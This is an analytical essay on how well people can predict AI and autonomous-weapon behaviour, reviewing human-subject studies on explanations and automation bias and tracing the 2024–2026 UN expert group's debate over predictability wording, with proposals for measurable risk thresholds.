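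Long experience with a model may not help people predict its mistakes if it fails on tasks where they don't expect it to. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from three families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and information editing. They placed every question on a scale from 0 to 100 according to how often participants in a human study expected an average person to fail it.

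How hard people found a question was a good general guide to whether the models would get it wrong. But the researchers found no set of questions easy enough that users could safely stop checking the answers, except simple science questions put to GPT-4. Models that could add very long numbers sometimes failed at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 did better than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Early models often avoided answering, which at least alerted the user, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In a second study, people checking the outputs often missed errors on difficult questions.

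These models date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones would get nearly all of the sums right, so the error rates are out of date. But a model that performs impressively once may still not do so consistently. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study, ran 12 language models three times each on a medical education task. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run, so someone who watched a single demonstration might have seen no problem.

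None of these experiments asked people to forecast what an AI agent would do over a series of actions it takes by itself. Someone with a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly, independently of the others, would have only a 36% chance of predicting all the steps in a 20-step sequence. They might still predict the final result if different sequences lead to it, so a test would have to score the steps and the result separately.

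### Knowing the formula and missing the mistake

If people predict badly because they don't know how a system works, showing them should help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants used a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its result. The researchers chose apartments for which the versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so they could attribute differences in participants' behaviour to the presentation.

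In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-factor formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's price. They could calculate much of the price themselves, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Those who saw all eight factors and their weights were the worst, probably because there was too much to take in. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, produced the same pattern.

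The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how few people would live there, so its price was much too high. People who were shown the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who were not, even though they could see how the model had reached it.

People without the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they expected it to give a lower price than it did. This wrong forecast probably left them with a more sensible price in mind when they made their own estimate. People with the formula correctly predicted the inflated price and then seem to have anchored on it. They may also have been too busy with the numbers to notice the bathrooms.

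Predicting a system's output is therefore a different skill from predicting its errors. A Patriot operator who knew the classification criteria could have predicted that the system would classify a jet descending at a certain speed as an anti-radiation missile. But that knowledge would have saved the Tornado only if the operator had also considered that the track might be a jet. The understanding that campaigners want, which includes where a system tends to fail, would be more useful than knowing the criteria alone.

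The third experiment, with 1,000 people, supports this explanation. Participants priced every apartment themselves before they encountered the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula. With it, both those who saw the formula and those who did not corrected the model more, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

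### Explanations that people like and explanations that work

The apartment formula was simple enough to display in full, but a large neural network is not. Designers can instead add explanations of individual outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five types of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of two networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

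The researchers took precautions that earlier studies had missed. They measured how well each student could predict the network before seeing any explanations, and they did not let explanations reveal the answer. They also selected cases so that the network was wrong half the time, which prevented students from succeeding just by working out the true answer. The table gives the results for the income records, where students predicted about 71% of outputs correctly without explanations.

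| Method | What the student saw | Change in correct predictions, in percentage points | Average rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The features that mattered most in this case, with weights | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that would reverse the output | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Anchor | A rule that usually gives this output when it applies | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +1.7 | 4.2 |
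| Composite | A combination of all four | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only the gain from LIME was statistically significant, and it could be anywhere between 2 and 20 points. Students gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating, although it hardly changed their accuracy. On film reviews, LIME had the highest rating of all but raised accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict correctly after seeing an explanation they rated highly.

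The researchers also grouped the results by type of test. The prototype method improved students' predictions by 9.5 points when the network was given an edited version of a case the students had already seen, but it did not help with entirely new cases. Across both groupings, the researchers made 20 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, one comparison would still be expected to look significant by chance. Two did, so the evidence for either method is suggestive at best.

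Other studies are also divided on whether explanations help people predict a model's output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews several. One found that highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. Another found that people could use some explanations of text classifiers to work out the output. The explanations that Schuff and colleagues tested changed only how predictable a program felt.

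The experiments give some support to both sides of the dispute about whether prediction depends on understanding. Explanations improved forecasts most clearly when they revealed a short rule that people could apply to a new case. Heat maps and lists of important words seldom reveal such a rule. If an armed force measured understanding by asking operators whether an explanation satisfied them, it could give a high score to an explanation that didn't change their predictions. It would do better to test whether an explanation improves predictions, and to report that result separately from how much people like the explanation.

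### Whether soldiers defer too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

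People with the least background in AI switched after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make an army's operators more deferential to it.

That reading needs caution because the rate counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Taking advice may be sensible for people who are that uncertain.

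*What is Human in Judgment?* is much more relevant because it repeated the test with soldiers in training, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

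The cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, as the researchers suggest, but the study can't establish this because they differed from the public in other ways. West Point selects its students, and the cadets knew more about AI and took the test three years later. They also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, against 52% for the public, though the adjusted result accounts for this.

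The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. About half of the advice was correct, so a 45% rate would mean cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The study counts cadets as following advice only if they switched, so the figure probably includes many who were right to begin with and had nothing to change. It therefore may not show that training failed to reduce distrust.

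Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Trained people seem to use information about a system's test record, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If an army overstates how well it has tested a system, its best-trained operators may be the most misled.

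The cadets' task was also very different from that of the Patriot crew, who had a minute to decide with lives at stake. The cadets made a ten-second judgement about a drawing of an aircraft, and no one's life depended on it. They had also seen the aircraft for themselves before they received any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw only a symbol that the software had already interpreted.

### Practising with failures

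The Army changed its training after 2003. According to Hawley, the new training acknowledged that the system is not always right, covered incidents like the ones in Iraq, and taught trainees how to question the software's classifications. But it was not substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, similar incidents still happened, particularly when events departed from the script.

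Trainers have to introduce failures deliberately, because trainees would otherwise see too few. If a system fails once in 100 engagements, about 37% of trainees who practise 100 times will never see it fail. The results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that trainees would learn more from a single failure than from a single success. But someone who sees ten failures in 100 exercises may expect the system to fail 10% of the time. Trainers can counter this by teaching the real rate separately and explaining which conditions produce the failures.

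Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases until they learn when to trust the system, and he warns against rote drills. A crew that has memorised the Tornado incident might recognise a missing transponder reply but still not know how to handle a false track. None of the published experiments described here has tested whether practice with one kind of failure helps operators predict another, although the value of such training depends on it.

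### Displays that state their limits

The red message in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study is the best evidence here that a warning can help. It worked because it described what was unusual about the particular apartment, whereas a general notice that the software may make mistakes would have applied to every apartment.

A comparable display might have shown the Patriot crew that the track also fitted an aircraft coming in to land, and that the battery had no codes for the simpler friend-or-foe query. It might have shown the tactical director that any launcher brought to ready would fire at once. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry similarly recommended modifying the Tornado's transponder so that every type of failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

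Designers can write such warnings only for problems that someone has foreseen. In the apartment study, the researchers already knew that the model overvalued bathrooms, and every warning they showed was justified. In military use, some warnings would be false alarms, and a crew that saw dozens a day might stop reading them.

The third apartment experiment suggests that operators should form their own judgment before they see the software's. An intelligence officer reviewing targets over several hours could easily do this, but a crew with one minute and no other view of the sky would have little to base a judgment on.

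### A second model that forecasts the first

Researchers are also developing models that predict whether another model will succeed at a task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested a simple version, which would alert the user to unusual cases. A more ambitious approach uses general ability scales. Developers rate how much of each ability a task demands, measure how much of each the model has, and estimate the chance of success from the difference. In a simplified form,

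chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

Suppose a language model scores 4 for arithmetic and 4 for geographical knowledge. A question about a convoy's arrival requires level 3 arithmetic, and the model has a 73% chance of getting that part right. The question also requires knowing an obscure mountain road, which is level 6 geography, and the model has a 12% chance of getting that part right. If the model needs both and the two are independent, its overall chance is about 9%. An officer who thought of the question as simple arithmetic would greatly overestimate that chance.

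This could help with the problem that Zhou and colleagues identified, since the scales can include demands that people overlook. It would help less with isolated lapses. A forecaster that relied mainly on difficulty would have given "Add 3913 and 92" a very high chance of success. It would have been right about most sums of that kind but would have missed the ones the AI system got wrong.

The second model also learns from the first model's past results, so it may work less well in conditions that its designers did not test, as an alarm for unfamiliar images may. An operator who came to rely on it might check the first model's answers less carefully. Armed forces would therefore need to score its forecasts in new conditions, for instance with the Brier score, and compare them with experienced operators' forecasts.

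### An experiment with air-defence crews

A convincing trial would use serving operators, a realistic simulator and the software they use on duty. Researchers would randomly assign 300 operators to five groups of 60. All would take the standard course, and four groups would each get one addition: practice with failures, a short explanation of what triggers the software and where it goes wrong, a display that warns about the current case, or a second model's forecast. The additions would take equal time, so that nobody benefited just from a longer course.

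Each operator would then handle 40 tracks. The software would misclassify eight of them, and four of those errors would involve a kind of fault that had not appeared in the courses, the displays or the second model's training data. Early in each track, before the software classified it, the operator would see the raw data and state how likely the software was to call the track hostile and how likely its classification was to be correct. The operator would then see the classification and have one minute to fire or hold.

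The researchers would score the two forecasts separately, since the apartment experiments suggest that an operator can improve at the first without improving at the second. They would also record how confident the operators felt, how often they shot down a friendly aircraft and how often they let a real missile through. Without the count of missed missiles, a group that had only become afraid to fire would appear to have improved.

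Researchers would need about 175 independent decisions per group to detect a fall in wrongful engagements from 18% to 8%, the difference between the public and the cadets. Sixty operators with eight faulty tracks each would make 480 decisions. The surplus helps because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other and so aren't fully independent. Comparisons limited to the unfamiliar faults would have only 240 decisions, so they would be less certain.

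The researchers could test the dispute between Article 36 and Wood on crews instead of testers. They would check whether the operators who learned what triggers the software forecast the unfamiliar errors better than those who had only practised with failures. If a group forecast the errors accurately but still fired on friendly aircraft as often as before, the researchers should next examine the one-minute limit and the rules of engagement.

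## How much predictability international rules should require

An experiment like that could measure how well crews predict a weapon's behaviour, but governments would still have to decide how well is good enough. The UN expert group argued about this from 2024 to 2026. Its task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would become a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any state in it can block a word. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between rounds of talks. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) pointed out that states had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument, but that working on the text could help them agree on the rules a treaty would need.

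### Five versions of the requirement

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the drafts and their dates. The December 2025 wording comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft. The source for the last week of talks is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-made transcripts. They often have "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), so other words may be slightly wrong too.

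| Version | Main wording on prediction |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | A ban on using weapons whose effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires |
| July 2026 | The same ban, plus targeting functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable", and requirements of traceability and explainability |
| August 2026, chair's suggestions | Targeting functions that are predictable and reliable, and functioning and effects that are predictable, explainable and traceable |
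| 3 September 2026 | Operation in an "adequately reliable" manner, and functioning and effects that are predictable and traceable |
| Adopted on 4 September 2026 | Use and anticipated effects that "can be understood" in different circumstances |

The December text never used the word "predictable", but three of its provisions called for prediction. Its ban applied to the effects of a weapon "in the circumstances of their use", so a forecast had to hold in those circumstances. It also said that states should make sure the people responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of attacks. The third provision called for testing and training so that people understood what the weapon would do in different circumstances.

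In paragraph 39(c), the July draft added a requirement that applies to the weapon itself. Some earlier draft must have contained the same terms, because France and Stop Killer Robots both described them as reinstated.

In August the chair proposed removing "adequately" from what was then paragraph 40(c), because he considered the word ambiguous. He also proposed requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. This second change was larger, because it required a prediction that only the weapon's user can make, in a paragraph mainly about design and testing. The manufacturer of a radar-hunting munition can show that it functions predictably, but can't know who will be near the radar.

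The 3 September revision dropped "explainable" and restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". Read literally, this wording would have required a weapon to be adequately reliable but completely predictable, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

The same revision changed the sentence that introduced these measures. Under earlier versions, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The new wording was only that these "can be understood", which does not require anyone to actually understand them. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the chair said the wording was changed because understanding is difficult to ensure. The United States had proposed the same phrase the day before.

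On the last evening the chair stopped the clock, and the group adopted its report that night. The adopted report appears not to include the four terms. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chair's summary of the report, which mentions none of them. He describes the report's measures for reducing risk as based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. He also refers to prohibitions, without giving their wording. Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

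### What the objectors said

Pakistan made the fullest case for the terms. Under the draft, people would judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that this judgement is possible only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and the weapon consistently behaves that way (reliability). It also argued that investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible for an attack. Many states agreed. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September, Spain called the terms "cornerstones" of compliance with the law, and Mexico and Peru also linked them to compliance or to human control. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with such technology, said that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon, and that the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense".

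The United States objected on legal grounds, saying that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because international humanitarian law (IHL) contains no such norm. It was willing to use some of the terms if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its proposed wording kept testing and reliability but left out predictability, traceability and explainability. But the Pentagon's own directive requires tests showing that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic surroundings, so the United States was not objecting to forecasting how a weapon will behave.

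The Americans were right that the treaties contain no rule about understanding weapons. Ireland replied that existing law is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the convention's protocol on mines already contains engineering requirements that go beyond general law. The paragraph also began with "should", so it would not have created a legal duty. But some states feared it would become one, and they had some reason for this fear, since its supporters openly wanted a treaty based on the text.

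Russia objected that the terms were vague, saying "we still do not understand exactly what they mean". It offered to work on definitions, and a day later a delegation from Nottingham University proposed some, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegation defined predictability as reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". This definition is clearer than the word alone and excludes forecasts that hold only on a test range, but it doesn't specify who must make the forecast or how accurate it must be.

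Russia was less opposed to prediction than this suggests. It proposed the wording "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments" for the neighbouring paragraph on testing. Under that wording, a state that expected to use a weapon in a city would simulate its use in a city, which would improve the state's forecasts more than including the word "predictable" would.

China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", and argued that international rules should not intrude too far into domestic affairs. The deletion would have left only "reliable", much as the American wording did. A weapon could pass a test of reliability alone even if nobody had tried to forecast its effects on civilians.

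Israel went further than most and also wanted to delete "anticipated" from the ban in paragraph 32. It said that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess civilian harm from the information available, and that unexpected things often happen in battle. This is a good argument against punishing a commander whose careful forecast turned out wrong, but a weaker one against paragraph 32, which concerned weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated. Nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage without being able to form an expectation of that harm. Switzerland made this point the next day, asking how anyone could assess collateral damage without predicting a weapon's effects.

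The states also differed over which terms to keep. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "traceable" and "explainable". The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use them widely. It said that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not to finding the person responsible, and suggested mentioning only explainability. The next day's draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". Dropping it probably hurt forecasting only a little, since experiments have found that many explanations do little to help people predict a system's next output. The omission could matter more after an attack. Italy argued that people also need explanations to find and correct a system's biases.

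### What "adequately" would mean

Nobody in the debate asked for perfect prediction. Türkiye warned that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and Pakistan, on the other side of the debate, said it was not seeking absolute predictability. A day earlier, according to the United Nations transcript, Singapore had said that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". Australia, France, Japan and Singapore supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom and Israel asked for "sufficiently".

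These words set different standards, depending on what the prediction has to be adequate for. Australia said a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgment and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. That standard requires more predictability where more civilians are at risk. Türkiye would also have accepted "to the extent feasible", which measures the effort instead of the result. A state that could not test a weapon among real city crowds could then say that it had made the weapon as predictable as was feasible, and use it there anyway.

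Utrecht University's delegation, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thought the group did not need the terms. It accepted that their meaning was uncertain, but said the ban in paragraph 32 already required being able to anticipate a weapon's effects, which "essentially means predictability". It thought the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapon covered explainability. Only traceability was largely missing, so it proposed a sentence telling states to keep operational logs. With that addition, it said, paragraph 40(c) could be removed without losing its substance.

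### A weapon tested in the desert and sent to a city

International rules can name predictability as a requirement, name it with a qualifier, or leave it implied by other rules. Suppose an autonomous weapon hunts armoured vehicles. In desert trials it passes 1,000 civilian vehicles and attacks none. By the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that it attacks no more than about 0.3% of the civilian vehicles it meets. On a typical desert flight it meets two, so the chance that it wrongly attacks one is at most about 0.6%.

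The army then sends the weapon to a city, where each flight meets 200 civilian vehicles. Even if the software performs exactly as it did in the desert, and its mistakes are independent, the upper limit becomes

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

Software tested only in the desert may well perform worse in a city, because its tests included no streets, shadows between buildings or half-hidden delivery vans. If it does behave differently there, an army can't use the desert results to put an upper limit on how badly it could perform.

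If a rule requires only that the weapon be "predictable", the result depends on how strictly someone reads that word. The weapon fails a strict reading even in the desert, since nobody can say exactly what it will attack. But its test record is excellent, so under a loose reading a ministry can certify it once and send it anywhere. Requiring predictable *effects*, as the August wording did, at least gives an official a reason to ask what the weapon would do in the city. A named standard is useful mainly because it can apply early. A buyer could refuse the weapon, or demand trials among buildings, long before any commander has to decide whether to launch it.

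If a rule requires only adequate predictability, much depends on what the predictability is for. Under Australia's version, the weapon is adequately predictable in the desert but clearly not in the city. A commander who knows only that the chance of a wrongful attack there could be 45% or more can't make a sound judgment about proportionality. But the army that wants to use the weapon also decides what is adequate. One state might accept a 5% chance of a wrongful attack on each flight and another only 0.1%, and both could truthfully say they comply.

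The implied standard, as worded in paragraph 32, deals with the city most directly. It is a prohibition that refers to the circumstances of use, so success in the desert doesn't justify using the weapon in a city. Its weakness is that it applies at the moment of attack, when the commander may have no other weapon, and doesn't require anyone to gather evidence beforehand. If Israel's reading prevailed, a commander who had asked for data on cities and found none might argue that this was a reasonable effort.

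The adopted formula, that anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood", is harder to apply. Its mention of different circumstances helps, but a manual that stated "tested only in desert, performance in cities unknown" would make the weapon's limitations understandable without giving the commander a forecast for cities. A good commander would read that and leave the weapon behind, but the formula works only if someone draws that conclusion.

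Legal reviews might not catch the problem either. The drafts called for states to review changes to an existing weapon that affect its targeting functions or its anticipated effects. In this example, the army has changed only where it uses the weapon.

In August the ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a tighter limit than the "military objects" in the December text. The ICRC's version would rule out targeting a civilian bus that is temporarily carrying troops, so the commander would have less to predict. It would not prevent an attack on a delivery van that the software mistakes for a tank.

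Of these options, a qualified standard with a stated purpose seems best for choosing and testing weapons, and a ban that refers to the circumstances of use seems best for deciding whether to launch one. States could adopt both, as the July draft roughly did. Dropping the word "predictable" matters less if the ban remains and states take it seriously, which is not certain. Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in the text binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go. A state that reads those obligations narrowly will therefore find little about prediction in the text that binds it.

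### The Review Conference

In its report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, the group recommended that states endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The UN General Assembly had already called for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiations".

At the United Nations preparatory meeting in September, states disagreed about the next stage. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, saying that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not solve the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China and the United Kingdom hoped for a new mandate that built on the report, but did not specify that it should lead to a treaty.

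The Review Conference in November 2026 had to choose between these positions. Because the group had recommended that the decision be made by consensus, Russia could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Austria could refuse another mandate that only allowed discussion.

The ICRC has recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons since 2021, but its August paper did not list one among the provisions missing from the draft. The paper described paragraphs 32 and 39(c) together as putting the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Without 39(c), at most paragraph 32 remains, so the ICRC has more reason to ask for a separate ban.

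The terms may return. Ireland said during the last week that it wanted them in the text so that "our successors can carry them forward", and regarded the elements as non-exhaustive. But if negotiators only restore the four words, they will have the same argument again, because the words do not specify how much predictability is enough.

### What a threshold would have to specify

A usable rule might read: *before each use, the commander must have evidence, from tests in conditions like those of the target area, that the chance of attacking a civilian object on that flight is below 1%, with 95% confidence.* The 1% is only illustrative, but the rule specifies who must make the forecast and when, the event to be forecast, the conditions, the acceptable risk and the strength of the evidence. None of the drafts contained all of these.

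The rule is very demanding in the city. If the weapon meets 200 civilian vehicles per flight, it could attack no more than about 0.005% of those it meets. To show that it stays within this limit, testers would need about 60,000 encounters with civilian vehicles in city conditions without a mistake, which few armies could arrange outside a simulator.

The commander could also meet the same limit by searching a smaller area. If the weapon searches one industrial street with ten civilian vehicles instead of a whole district, it can have an error rate of 0.1%, which testers could show with about 3,000 error-free encounters. A threshold for each flight therefore lets armies choose between more testing and tighter limits on use. It also prevents them from unknowingly applying desert test results to a city, because the calculation includes the number of vehicles.

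An international rule would need more than one threshold for the chance of error, with a stricter limit for mistakes that could kill many people. A 1% chance of hitting a full bus is much worse than a 1% chance of hitting an empty parked car. The rule would also have to require a new forecast after a software update, a move to new surroundings or a change in the enemy's jamming. Meeting the threshold could only be a minimum requirement, because an attack that met it could still be disproportionate if the target had little military value.

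States have already accepted numerical limits in the same convention. The technical annex to its amended protocol on mines requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. However, a mine's timer is easier to test than software that classifies vehicles. A manufacturer can test the timer fairly well on a range, since the result will not change much with the number of people nearby, whereas the software's error rate depends heavily on where the weapon is and what the enemy does.

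Verification would be difficult too. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates both insisted on protecting commercially sensitive technology, and few armies would publish the conditions in which their weapons fail. As a less ambitious first step, each state could set its own figure for acceptable risk and have its commanders record a forecast before every use, together with the tests behind it. The army would keep these records with the operational logs that Utrecht University proposed. If a weapon was forecast to make one wrongful attack in 100 flights but made eight, investigators could show that the forecast was wrong and ask why the army had kept using the weapon.
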